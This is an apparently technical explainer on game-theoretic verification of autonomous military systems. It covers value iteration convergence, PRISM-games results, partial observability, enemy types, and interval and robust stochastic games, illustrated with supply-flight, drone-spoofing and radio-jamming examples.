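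As in turn-based games, the number after k rounds is what the player can guarantee within k moves, so a drone with fuel for nine rounds can guarantee exactly 0.9. In effect, it draws one of ten equally likely plans before it starts, which are to run in one of rounds 1 to 9 or never to run. The opponent can defeat only one of these plans, whatever it does.

### When to stop

The usual stopping rule looks only at the change from one round to the next. For hide or run, that change soon becomes much smaller than the remaining error:

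| Round | Computed value | Change in this round | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.0091 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.9901 | 0.000099 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0.000000999 | 0.000999 |

The change in round k is 1/(k(k + 1)), while the remaining error is 1/(k + 1). If the calculation stops once the change falls below one in a million, it stops in round 1,000 with an error of almost 0.001, about a thousand times the threshold.

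An error of 0.001 would rarely change a decision about a weapon, but the same rule gives far larger errors in other games. *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, 2010) studies a guessing game called Purgatory, whose smallest version has the same matrix as hide or run. One player hides a number from 1 to m, and the other has to guess it N times in a row. The guesser goes back to the start after guessing too low and loses the game after guessing too high. The value is 1, for much the same reason as before.

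They ran *strategy iteration* on the version with m = 2 and N = 7. This method is related to value iteration, but it improves a complete strategy at each step and gets at least as close to the true value as value iteration does in the same number of steps. The computed value was 0.134 after 10,000 steps, 0.165 after 100,000 and 0.248 after 100 million. Between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, it rose by an average of about three in ten million per step. A program set to stop when the value changed by less than one in a million in a step would therefore have stopped by step 100,000 and reported at most 0.165 for a game whose value is 1.

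### How slow and how small

Hansen and colleagues proved that on games such as Purgatory, both methods can need a *doubly exponential* number of rounds, roughly 2 to the power of m^N, where N is the number of positions and m the number of actions. By their bound, with m = 2 and N = 10, value iteration's estimate is still below 0.1 after four billion rounds. With N = 20, it would still be below 0.01 after almost 2¹⁰²⁴ rounds, a number with 309 digits. Even a game with one position can be slow if the players have many actions. With five each, getting within 0.01 of the value takes more than seven million rounds. Hansen and colleagues also proved an upper bound of the same doubly exponential form on the number of rounds needed.

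Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015), in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*, showed that the smallest non-zero probability a near-optimal strategy has to use can be doubly exponentially small in the size of the game, for either player. Even in a game with only three states, two of which end the game, it can be exponentially small in the number of actions. For the seven-guess Purgatory, a strategy that guarantees a probability of winning above 0.9 needs about 64 decimal digits of precision to write down.

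In a turn-based game, a strategy is a short proof that the value reaches a threshold, and anyone can check it, but in a concurrent game the proof may be too long to write down. The best known general method for deciding whether the value reaches a threshold needs only polynomial memory, but it is far too slow for practical use. Exact values don't always help either, because they can be irrational. According to *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), the values of two states in one game can also differ by a doubly exponentially small amount.

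Theorists built these worst cases to be hard, and models of real engagements may be much easier. A strategy that needs an event with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁴ would also be useless in a weapon. But the usual stopping rule ends the calculation when the values almost stop changing, and in a slow game this can happen before the calculation has finished.

### Bounds from both sides

*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) lists several methods that bound the value of a turn-based game from above and below. Once the two bounds are within 2ε of each other, their midpoint is within ε of the true value (*Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration*, 2025). Such methods took longer to develop for concurrent games. One published stopping rule produced "upper bounds" below the true value in some games, and a later one could fail to converge when a game contained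 loops.

*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) gave the first stopping rule with a valid proof. It illustrates the difficulty with a slippery version of hide or run. When the player runs and the opponent waits, the player gets home, stays put, or falls and gets wet, each with probability 1/3. Iterating from below gives 0.25, then 0.36, and approaches the true value of 0.5.

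Iteration from above starts at 1 and stays there. While the hiding state has an upper bound of 1, hiding scores 1 whether the opponent throws or waits, so the calculation selects hiding in every round. It therefore counts a win that never comes if the opponent keeps waiting. The remedy is to find the sets of states where play could continue for ever and lower their upper bounds to what the player can achieve by leaving. The difficult part was defining "leaving" when both players randomise, since in hide or run every strategy that leaves is slightly worse than another that also leaves.

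The new rule's worst case is still doubly exponential, but it lets the user see how far the calculation has got. Grobelna and colleagues left an implementation in PRISM-games to future work. For concurrent games, version 3.0 of the tool used "classical convergence criteria" (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020, *PRISM-games 3.0*), meaning the rule that fails on Purgatory.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by adding a time limit to the requirement. Checking "deliver within 60 moves" takes exactly 60 rounds of value iteration. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020) confirm in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* that the computation for such finite requirements is exact. A limit is usually also more realistic, because fuel and batteries run out. If the requirement must stay open-ended, the evaluator can fix the strategy the tool found and compute its floor, which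 again requires solving only an MDP.

### What PRISM-games has solved

*Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, reports the first tests of concurrent games in PRISM-games. Two of the models are close to military problems. In the jamming model, a radio user and an attacker each pick a channel in every time slot, while chance decides which channels are occupied. The tool computes the highest probability with which the user can get at least half of its messages through. In the intrusion model, a defender picks a detection library in each round and an attacker picks an attack. Each library detects only certain attacks, and the defender wants to keep the total damage low.

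The largest version of each model that they reported was:

| Model | Length | States | Transitions | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio jamming | 25 slots | 46,801 | 6,915,744 | 3.5 minutes |
| Intrusion detection | 200 rounds | 4,781 | 13,516 | 72 seconds |
| Futures market with two investors | 9 months | 116,838 | 561,538 | 90 seconds |
| Network services bought on trust | 9 services | 2,993,308 | 11,461,723 | 76 minutes |

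Most of the computing time goes into solving a matrix game in every state, repeatedly. The size of the model explains only part of that time, since doubling the intrusion game from 100 to 200 rounds doubled the number of states but made the main calculation take more than four times as long. Three million states is a respectable size for research software but small for an air battle, where seven objects with ten possible positions each already give ten million combinations.

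Turn-based versions of the jamming and intrusion models would be pointless, because both games depend on neither player knowing the other's current choice. An attacker who moved second would jam the channel the user had chosen, or pick an attack that the running library can't detect. A defender who moved second would have the same unfair advantage.

In the futures market example, two investors decide each month whether to invest, and the market can bar them. Over three months, the first investor can guarantee an expected profit of 3.75 if the players take turns and about 4.33 if they choose at the same time. To guarantee the higher profit, the first investor invests in the first month with a probability of about 0.49, and the later probabilities depend on how the shares have performed and what the other investor has done. Hiding a choice doesn't help if the enemy can predict it. In an earlier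 version with a single investor, simultaneous choice brought no gain because the market could work out the best month to invest without seeing the investor's decision.

Turn-based models are not always conservative. In the network model, a user tries to obtain services without paying, and the providers warn each other about unpaid bills. The turn-based version completes each purchase before the next begins, so the warning always arrives in time. With simultaneous requests, the user gets more unpaid services before the providers can react. A turn-based model of air defence could similarly underestimate the threat from a raid by letting the defenders deal with each attacker and update their picture before the next one arrives.

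### Equilibria and guarantees

All these guarantees are *zero-sum*: they assume that the opponent's goal is the exact opposite of the system's. PRISM-games can also handle players whose goals differ without being opposites, by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. If there are several equilibria, the tool can select the one with the highest total payoff across all players. In the zero-sum supply flight, the aircraft's probability of 3/8 and the enemy's of 1/2 form an equilibrium, so the zero-sum and equilibrium analyses agree, but they can differ when the enemy has other interests.

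Suppose the battery for the High route has to come from a city the enemy also wants to defend, and the enemy considers moving it as bad as a rise of 0.4 in the chance that the supplies arrive. In equilibrium, the enemy still prepares against High half the time, because that keeps the aircraft indifferent between its routes. The aircraft now flies High with probability 7/8, which makes the enemy indifferent between its preparations. The success probability is still 0.65.

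This 0.65 is no longer a guaranteed minimum. If the analyst is wrong about the city and the enemy always prepares against High, the aircraft gets through with probability 7/8 × 0.4 + 1/8 × 0.8 = 0.45, which is worse than always flying Low. An equilibrium figure holds only if the enemy has the goals the model assumes and plays its equilibrium strategy.

Small errors about motives can also change which equilibrium the tool selects. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three cars at an intersection. In the best equilibrium for the group, the second car gives way to the other two. The paper then makes the second driver reckless by reducing that driver's penalty for a three-way crash from 1,000 to 4.5. In the new best equilibrium, the second car goes first and the other two give way.

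Equilibria are more useful for friendly systems, because the designer knows their goals and can write their software. For two robots crossing a grid in opposite directions, an equilibrium gave a higher average chance of success than having one robot pursue that goal alone. The zero-sum form is normally right for an enemy because it doesn't require knowing what the enemy values. An enemy with a city to protect will often do less harm to the supply flight than the model assumes, but it can't do more with the actions listed in the model.

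## Hidden moves and unknown enemy types

A weapon may lack three kinds of information about its enemy. The first is what the enemy is choosing at this moment, which a concurrent game already covers. The second is what the enemy did earlier, such as where it moved a launcher overnight. The third is what kind of enemy it is, as when the weapon's own side has never seen the design of the air defence. Hidden past moves lead to problems that no algorithm can solve in general. An unknown design is often easier to handle because it stays the same throughout the engagement, so evidence about it doesn't go out of date.

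### Acting on an unreliable report

When a reconnaissance drone showed the aircraft where the defence was, the supply flight had a value of 0.80, but only if the drone was always right. Suppose instead that its report is correct with probability 0.8, whichever route the enemy has prepared against. The aircraft's best strategy is then to fly Low after a report of "High", and to fly High only three times in four after a report of "Low":

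- If the enemy has prepared against High, a false "Low" arrives with probability 0.2. The aircraft flies High with probability 0.15 and succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.74.
- If the enemy has prepared against Low, a true "Low" arrives with probability 0.8. The aircraft flies High with probability 0.6 and succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.74.

The value of this game is 0.74. If the report is correct with probability r, the value is 0.5 + 0.3r, which rises from 0.65 when the report is no better than a coin toss to 0.80 when it is always correct. Software that always acted as if the report were correct would guarantee only 0.72.

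The aircraft's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each possible state, given everything it has observed. Calculating this belief from a report with Bayes' rule also requires knowing how often the enemy prepares against each route, which the enemy decides. The enemy's best strategy here is to prepare against High 80 per cent of the time. After a report of "Low", the two preparations are then equally likely, and the aircraft has no reason to prefer either route.

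A *partially observable stochastic game* is the general form of this problem. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, define the *one-sided* version, in which only one player's view is restricted. It takes a concurrent game and adds:

- a set of observations
- an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation, depending on the state and both players' actions
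- a probability distribution over starting states

The system's strategy can depend only on its own past actions and observations, while the enemy's can depend on everything. If the enemy has no choices, the game becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model for robots with imperfect sensors.

Assuming the enemy sees everything is the cautious choice, as in turn-based games, and it also simplifies the game. According to *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a fully informed enemy can compute the system's belief as well as the system can, whereas two partially informed players would each have to guess what the other believes.

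### What no algorithm can do

In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that some questions about POMDPs are *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. One such question is whether any strategy reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold.

Even an approximate answer can't always be computed. Suppose a vehicle receives no observations and has to follow a fixed list of commands, and either some list succeeds with a probability of at least 0.99 or every list succeeds with a probability of at most 0.01. No algorithm can tell, for every such model, which is true. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) states this for any pair of probabilities 1 − ε and ε with ε below one half. A stochastic game with hidden moves is at least as hard,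 because it includes the POMDP as a special case.

This means no version of PRISM-games could compute the value of every open-ended mission with hidden information to within a stated error, however fast the computer. Many individual models can still be solved, and PRISM and Storm can compute correct lower and upper bounds for POMDPs. But *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that these bounds are not guaranteed to converge to the same value.

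The result concerns the search for a strategy and doesn't prevent an evaluator from checking existing software. If the software has finite memory and the enemy sees everything, the evaluator only needs to solve an MDP to compute the software's floor. But the evaluator may never find out how far that floor is below the game value.

A time limit removes the undecidability, because the system can then see only a finite number of histories. For POMDPs, the time-limited problem is PSPACE-complete, which means a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, but the time probably grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In practice this restricts the method to short engagements. Fijalkow and colleagues note that the best probability of avoiding a set of states forever, such as a protected zone, can be approximated in every POMDP, even though the best probability of reaching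 a target can't. An active enemy makes the analysis harder. According to *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009), deciding whether a player has any chance of staying safe takes exponential time in the worst case for POMDPs, but doubly exponential time for stochastic games with partial information.

### A drone that cannot trust its position

Some hidden-information games can be rewritten as ordinary ones. *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (Elfar, Wang and Pajic, 2019) does this for a drone that has to cross an 8 × 8 map to a target without entering hazard zones. An attacker falsifies the drone's satellite navigation, so when the navigation shows the drone flying north, it may be flying north-east or north-west. Each error is small enough to escape automatic detection, but the errors add up. The drone can prompt a human operator to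 compare its camera picture with the map. If this check succeeds, the drone recovers its true position.

PRISM-games can't solve this game directly, because it assumes that both players see the full state. It would produce a strategy such as "turn left if the attacker has pushed you east", which is useless to a drone that can't see the push. Elfar, Wang and Pajic therefore changed the order of moves:

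1. The drone makes several moves, which the model stores in a queue.
2. The drone calls for an operator check.
3. The attacker goes through the queue and chooses the true direction of each move.
4. Chance decides whether the check succeeds, with a probability that depends on both the true position and the position the drone believes in.
5. After a successful check, a new round starts from the true position. After a failed one, the model discards the attacker's choices, and the drone flies on or asks again.

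The drone in this *delayed-action game* can't react to the attack because, in the model, the attack hasn't happened yet. Both players see the full state, so PRISM-games can solve the game. But the attacker knows the drone's moves in advance, and after a failed check it can choose different deflections for moves it has already falsified. Both advantages make the guarantee more conservative, and Elfar, Wang and Pajic warn that this can leave no feasible plan.

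The method works because the drone learns nothing about its true position between checks. It wouldn't work for the unreliable report in the supply flight. That report depends on the enemy's preparation and arrives before the aircraft chooses its route, so the enemy's move can't be postponed until after that choice.

They first used PRISM-games to plan each leg of the mission. For each starting square, it computed the flight plan most likely to end in a successful check at an acceptable checkpoint without hitting a hazard first. If the attacker could start after two moves, the best time for the first check was after four moves. They then joined the legs into a model of the whole mission. With the drone's plan for every leg fixed, this model was an MDP with 6,212 states. They used it to compute the lowest and highest probabilities of reaching the target within a given number of checks.

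With fewer than three checks, the lowest probability of success was zero, because at least one attack in the model always kept the drone from its target. With three checks, the plan's chance of success was 33.7 per cent against the worst attack in the model and 94.4 per cent if the attacker happened to do whatever suited the drone best. This range is not a confidence interval, and there is no reason to treat the middle as more likely than the ends. An approval board that knows nothing about the attacker's intentions can rely only on the 33.7 per cent. A different plan might have a higher minimum, since this one maximises the chance of success on each leg separately instead of over the whole mission.

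The floor also depends on limits on the attacker. It can turn the drone by at most one compass step per move, because other systems are supposed to catch larger errors. It must also wait at least one move before it starts attacking, an assumption meant to keep the modelled drone from bouncing around the target forever.

The success rate of the operator checks is easier to justify, because it concerns the drone's own side and testers can measure it. A companion paper by Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, reports an experiment in which 36 people made 641 attempts at the task. Those who compared road patterns were wrong 15.0 per cent of the time, and those who compared terrain were wrong 20.4 per cent of the time. On that paper's larger map, the drone needed more than four checks before it had any guaranteed chance of reaching the target.

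Model size is the other constraint. In the 8 × 8 study, the model of one leg grew from 11,608 states with four moves between checks to 876,550 states with seven.

Khakpour and Parker (2022), in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*, rewrote a hidden-information game in another way, for a computer network whose defender can't see all of an intruder's steps. They merged each run of invisible steps with the next visible one and multiplied the probabilities, so that two steps with success rates of 0.74 and 0.92 became one with 0.68. They proved that this gives correct results only if the defender can see everything meant to trigger a defence, and only for requirements that don't count steps, so the method can't check a time limit. In their example, the defender could guarantee a 0.31 probability of blocking the attack when it could respond to two kinds of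 intruder action, 0.67 with four and 0.68 with six. Results like these could help a buyer decide how many sensors are worth paying for.

### Harsanyi's types

So far the enemy's capabilities have been known, and only its moves have been hidden. In the late 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi found a way to model an opponent whose nature is also unknown. The modeller lists the possible kinds of opponent, called *types*, and gives each a prior probability. The game then begins with a random draw of the type, which only the opponent sees. This turns the enemy's unknown design into an unseen chance move, which game theory could already handle. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) traces current research on such games back to this idea.

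Harsanyi's device makes a compromise possible between average-case and worst-case models. The analyst puts probabilities on the enemy's designs but none on what the enemy does with them. A strategy s then scores

Σ μ(t) · min P(s, e), summed over the types t,

where μ(t) is the prior probability of type t and the minimum covers only the options e that type t has.

Suppose intelligence officers think that with probability 0.7 the enemy's equipment can only be set up against Low, and that with probability 0.3 the enemy can prepare against either route. The scores are:

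| Aircraft's strategy | Enemy can only prepare against Low (0.7) | Enemy can prepare against either (0.3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always High | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Always Low | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High with probability 3/8 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Always flying High is the best strategy, with a score of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. It remains the best as long as the probability of facing the limited enemy is above one half. The score doesn't depend on a forecast of the more capable enemy's behavior, because the calculation assumes that this enemy always prepares against High.

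But nobody should expect to see a success rate of 0.75, because the enemy's design doesn't change from flight to flight. Out of a hundred flights, about ninety will get through if the enemy is limited, and perhaps only forty if it isn't. Flying more often averages out the weather and fuze failures but not the uncertainty about the design. An approval file that gives only the 0.75 would hide this, so it should also give the 0.40 and the type of enemy it applies to.

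An enemy may also hide its type on purpose. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed that in repeated games, a player with private information should sometimes reveal it only gradually. Suppose the aircraft makes two flights, and its side learns after the first which route the enemy had prepared against. The aircraft flies High until it has seen a defence prepared for High, and then switches to the 3/8 mix. If a capable enemy prepares against High at once, the aircraft's chances of success on the two flights are 0.40 and 0.65. If the enemy first pretends to be limited, they are 0.90 and 0.40. Pretending is better for the enemy if the second load is worth more than twice as much as the first. An enemy's poor defence against routine flights is therefore weak evidence about what it can do against an important one.

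*Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2025) applies the same structure to attack and defence in continuous space and time, and assumes that both players know the list of types and the prior. This is a strong assumption for a secret weapon. Harsanyi's prior covered only the types, and he used game theory to determine their actions. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey later disputed this division.

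### One strategy for every type

An evaluator who doesn't trust the 0.7 can require one strategy to work for every type. In a *multi-environment* model, several versions of an MDP or POMDP share the same states and actions but have different probabilities. The system doesn't know which version is real, and its score is its success probability in the worst one. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues suggest using such models when experts disagree, with one version for each expert and no ranking of the experts. For the supply flight, the best strategy under this requirement is again the 3/8 mix, which scores 0.65. The enemy who can prepare against either route has every option that the limited one has, so adding the limited type doesn't change the worst case.

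Bordais and Raskin (2026) proved in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* that the best worst-case value equals the lowest value that any prior would give. Someone who wants a guarantee without a prior is therefore in effect using the least favourable prior. In the original supply flight, with the enemy's two preparations as the environments, that lowest value is again 0.65. The prior that produces it gives each preparation a probability of one half, which is also the enemy's best mix.

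A player can also learn which environment it is in. Bordais and Raskin give the example of a deck with two copies of one card and one of another, where the player has to guess which card is duplicated. If the player starts with a belief of 3/4 that it is card 2, drawing card 2 raises this to 6/7, while drawing card 1 lowers it to 3/5. No number of draws makes the player certain, but with enough draws the chance of a correct guess gets as close to 1 as the player wants. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) generalizes this into a two-phase strategy. The player first repeats an action that has different odds in different environments and counts the outcomes, then switches to the plan that suits the likelier environment. A drone could identify a radar this way by flying past it repeatedly, provided it had enough fuel and was not shot down.

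The environment never changes, so the system can't lose information it has gained, which makes the problem much easier. Fijalkow and colleagues proved that in a multi-environment MDP with a prior, an algorithm can approximate the probability of reaching a goal as closely as one likes, which is impossible for POMDPs in general. Bordais and Raskin's theorem extends this to the worst-case value.

The advantage disappears if the system can't see the rest of the state either. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for missions with a time limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete even when the environments differ only in how likely the system is to see the true state. That makes it as hard as the problem for multi-environment POMDPs in general. An evaluator would be in a similar position if they knew everything about an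 enemy's air defence except how well their own sensors could detect it.

Bovy, Suilen and colleagues showed that their multi-environment models are one-sided games in which the enemy moves only once, by choosing the environment at the start, and cannot adapt afterwards. This suits a missile whose guidance follows fixed rules, but not a battery commander who can change plans halfway through. Modeling such a commander requires a full one-sided game, with several options for each enemy type.

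A modeller could get round this by adding types for different ways of behaving. *Orchestrating Level-$K$ Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026), for example, has a player choose from a fixed library of strategies against an opponent whose level of rationality is unknown. But then "an enemy who always prepares against High" could also be a type, and a prior over such types amounts to a prior over the enemy's choices. The score of 0.75 keeps its meaning only if each type describes what a design can do and the analysis assumes the worst case for how the enemy uses it.

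## Ranges of probability in place of exact numbers

The supply flight's four success probabilities have been exact so far, but tests can only estimate such probabilities. If testers fire 1,000 fuzes and 50 fail, the true failure rate probably lies between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. An *interval model* can use that range instead of the single figure of 5 per cent. It gives each probability a lower and an upper bound, and the analysis assumes the worst values within them.

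A range of probability can describe either a chance event or an enemy's choice. "The fuze fails between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent of the time" describes a chance event. Nobody decides when a fuze fails, and further tests will narrow the range. "The enemy prepares against High at most 30 per cent of the time" describes a choice, and the enemy can exceed 30 per cent tomorrow. A range on a chance event makes the guarantee more cautious because it replaces an exact number, whereas a range on the enemy's choices makes it less cautious because it replaces the assumption that the enemy may do anything.

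### Nature as an extra opponent

An *interval MDP* has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, but each transition has a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. A distribution over the next states is allowed if every probability lies within its bounds and they sum to 1. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) also require the lower bounds to sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, since otherwise no distribution would fit. A *robust MDP* is more general because it attaches a set of allowed distributions, of any shape, to each state and action.

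Theorists define what such a model guarantees by adding an imagined player called *nature*. Each time the system acts, nature picks the allowed distribution that is worst for the system. Nature is only a way of taking a minimum over these distributions, but adding it turns the interval MDP into a turn-based game, so the methods for such games apply.

Nature's best move is easy to compute. Imagine that an aircraft crossing the first of two defended strips can come through intact, come through damaged, or be lost. Its chance of completing the mission from there is 0.65, 0.30 or 0:

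| Outcome | Chance of success from there | Allowed range | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 0 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Damaged | 0.30 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Intact | 0.65 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 |

Nature first gives every outcome its lower bound, which uses up 0.7 of the probability. It then assigns the remaining 0.3, starting with the worst outcome. "Lost" gets 0.2, which brings it to its upper bound, and "damaged" gets the last 0.1. The guaranteed chance of success is 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.35, compared with 0.415 at the midpoints of the ranges.

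### Letting nature join the enemy

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extended this idea to games in which both sides choose at the same time. A *robust concurrent game* replaces the single distribution T(s, a, b, ·) for each state s and pair of actions a and b with a set of allowed distributions. In the interval version, a lower and an upper bound on each probability define the set. The robust value is the game value when the guarantee must also hold for every allowed choice of probabilities.

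In a zero-sum game, the enemy and nature have the same objective, so He and Parker merge them into one opponent. This avoids a game with three players, which would be much harder to solve. After each pair of actions, they insert an extra state where only the merged opponent acts, picking the distribution. The result is an ordinary concurrent game with two players, and its value equals the robust value of the original.

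A range contains infinitely many distributions, but the standard methods need a finite list of actions. The allowed distributions form a *polytope*, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The success probability is linear in the distribution, so its minimum occurs at a corner, and the opponent needs only the corners as actions. Even with 21 possible outcomes, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42, the polytope has 3,879,876 corners. The greedy method in the table above finds the worst corner by sorting the outcomes, without listing the corners, so the program doesn't need to build the expanded game.

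In each round of value iteration, the program therefore does two things at every state:

1. For each pair of actions, it finds nature's worst distribution, using the previous round's numbers, and computes the resulting chance of success.
2. It solves the matrix game made up of these chances, as it would with exact probabilities.

In the supply flight, let each of the four success probabilities be up to 0.05 higher or lower than the table gives. There are only two outcomes, so nature makes "lost" as likely as it can:

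| | Enemy prepares against High | Enemy prepares against Low |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flies High | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Aircraft flies Low | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The best mix is still to fly High with probability 3/8, and the value falls from 0.65 to 0.60. (With two strips it falls from 0.4225 to 0.36, a larger share.)

Lowering every entry by the same amount never changes the best mix, but unequal ranges can. If only the 0.4 is uncertain and might be as low as 0.3, the aircraft should fly High one time in three, which guarantees about 0.633, compared with 0.6125 for the old mix.

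The program can also put nature on the aircraft's side, which gives a game value of 0.70 when all four ranges extend 0.05 either way. The true game value then lies between 0.60 and 0.70 if the ranges contain the true figures. Reading such bounds as confidence intervals, as He and Parker suggest, is reasonable only if the input ranges were confidence intervals, and even then the confidence drops. If each of the four ranges has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true figure, the chance that all four do could be as low as 80 per cent. In a model with thousands of estimated probabilities, each range needs a much higher chance of containing the true figure.

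### Why nature's timing makes no difference

In the turn-based versions of the supply flight, the order of moves made the difference between 0.50 and 0.80. But He and Parker proved that the value is the same whether nature fixes all the probabilities before the players act or waits until both have chosen, even though waiting gives it more information.

In the supply flight, for example, Nature's worst figure for "High against a defence prepared for High" is 0.35, however often that pair of choices comes up. The worst figures for the other three entries don't depend on frequency either. Nature can therefore set the whole table in advance and has no reason to change it after seeing the players' choices. Seeing the table early doesn't help the aircraft, because it could have worked out the same figures itself.

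The general proof uses the merged game, in which the highest probability that the system can guarantee equals the lowest limit that the enemy and nature can jointly impose, so the order of the maximum and the minimum does not affect the result. The program can therefore let nature move first and do nature's calculation only once per pair of actions in each round. If nature had to respond to the players' strategies, the program would have to repeat the calculation for every pair of mixed strategies.

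He and Parker also state that each player has an optimal strategy that needs no memory. That is slightly too strong for a player who has to reach a target. Hide or run is an interval game whose ranges have zero width, and the player who has to reach the target has no optimal strategy in it. The result about nature's timing still holds, because it concerns only the game's value.

### The cost in computing time

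To test the method, He and Parker added it to PRISM-games and ran it on existing benchmarks, including the radio-jamming and intrusion models. They turned each probability other than 0 and 1 into a range, usually 0.01 either way. Some of the results were:

| Game | Type | States | Time, exact probabilities | Time, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio jamming, 12 slots | zero-sum | 1,623 | 1.4 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
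| Two robots on a 12 × 12 grid | zero-sum | 20,450 | 16 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Network services bought on trust | zero-sum | 104,897 | 59 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Users sharing a radio channel | zero-sum | 2,237,981 | 78 minutes | 71 minutes |
| Two robots on a 12 × 12 grid | equilibrium | 20,450 | 8.6 seconds | 48 minutes |
| Users sharing a radio channel, with a deadline | equilibrium | 413,035 | 4 seconds | 55 minutes |

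They report that zero-sum games with ranges took at most twice as long as games with exact probabilities. The small jamming model slightly exceeds that, but the difference is a second and a half. The largest game was faster with ranges because its values settled in 327 rounds instead of 343. An evaluator who can solve a zero-sum model with exact numbers can therefore almost always solve it with ranges.

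Equilibria take far more computation. When the players' goals aren't opposites, nature can't join one side, so He and Parker have it minimise the players' combined payoff. They also require a *robust equilibrium*, in which no player would gain by changing strategy, whichever of the allowed probabilities hold. To check this, the program has to solve a further interval MDP for each player in every candidate equilibrium. A robust equilibrium may not exist. If a player has two actions whose ranges for the probability of success overlap, either could be better, so no choice is best under all allowed probabilities. The program found no robust equilibrium in one of the robot benchmarks.

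Small ranges can have a large effect on the results. In the jamming model, the user's guaranteed chance of getting at least half of its messages through in 12 slots fell from 0.77 to 0.71, although no single probability moved by more than 0.01.

Where a player tries to keep an expected cost low, the published values with ranges are lower than those with exact probabilities. For the robot on the 12 × 12 grid, the cost drops from 13.15 to 12.84. A worst case over ranges that include the exact probabilities can't be lower than the exact case, so nature's choice of probabilities seems to have favoured the robot in those runs. Anyone using the tool to bound expected losses would need to check whether nature is set to work for or against the player. The tool also keeps the usual stopping rule, which He and Parker acknowledge doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

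### Ranges that move together

The method assumes that nature chooses the probabilities separately for each state and each pair of actions, a property called *rectangularity*, but real uncertainties often share a cause. For example, all the doubt about the supply flight might come from the cloud forecast. Thicker cloud than expected would make both High figures 0.05 better and both Low figures 0.05 worse, and thinner cloud would do the reverse. Each figure would still be within 0.05 of its value in the table, but the High and Low figures couldn't all be at their lowest together. The 3/8 mix would then guarantee 0.6375. The method would still give 0.60, because it lets nature choose thin cloud for one route and thick cloud for the other.

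This error is always on the cautious side, since separate ranges allow everything that linked ones do and more. Letting the fuze failure rate change at every step also errs on the cautious side, since a real fuze has one rate. This makes no difference for open-ended missions, because a fixed rate can produce an equally bad outcome, but with a time limit the worst rate can depend on the number of steps left. Researchers accept these errors because models with linked uncertainties are often too hard to solve, even with a single decision-maker.

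*Polytopal Stochastic Games* (Castro and D'Argenio, 2025) offers a partial remedy for turn-based games. It describes the allowed probabilities by any linear equations and inequalities, so a modeller can relate the probabilities of an action's outcomes to one another as well as bound each one. For the aircraft that may be intact, damaged or lost, tests might show that a hit damages it at least 1.5 times as often as it destroys it. A linear inequality can express that ratio, which separate bounds on each probability cannot. With this inequality added to the earlier ranges, nature can assign "lost" a probability of at most 0.24, and the guarantee rises from 0.35 to 0.368.

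In the paper's example, one robot tries to cross a grid while another tries to catch it, and mud and slopes make both of them slide. On level ground with an uncertainty factor of 0.2, sliding left must be at least 0.8 times as likely as sliding right, and vice versa. The terrain hinders the first robot and helps the second.

Castro and D'Argenio show that optimal strategies in these games are still deterministic and memoryless, and that deciding whether the value reaches a threshold is still in both NP and co-NP. As with interval games, it is enough to consider the corners of each polytope. But each set of inequalities covers the outcomes of only one action, so it can't link the High and Low figures in the cloud example.

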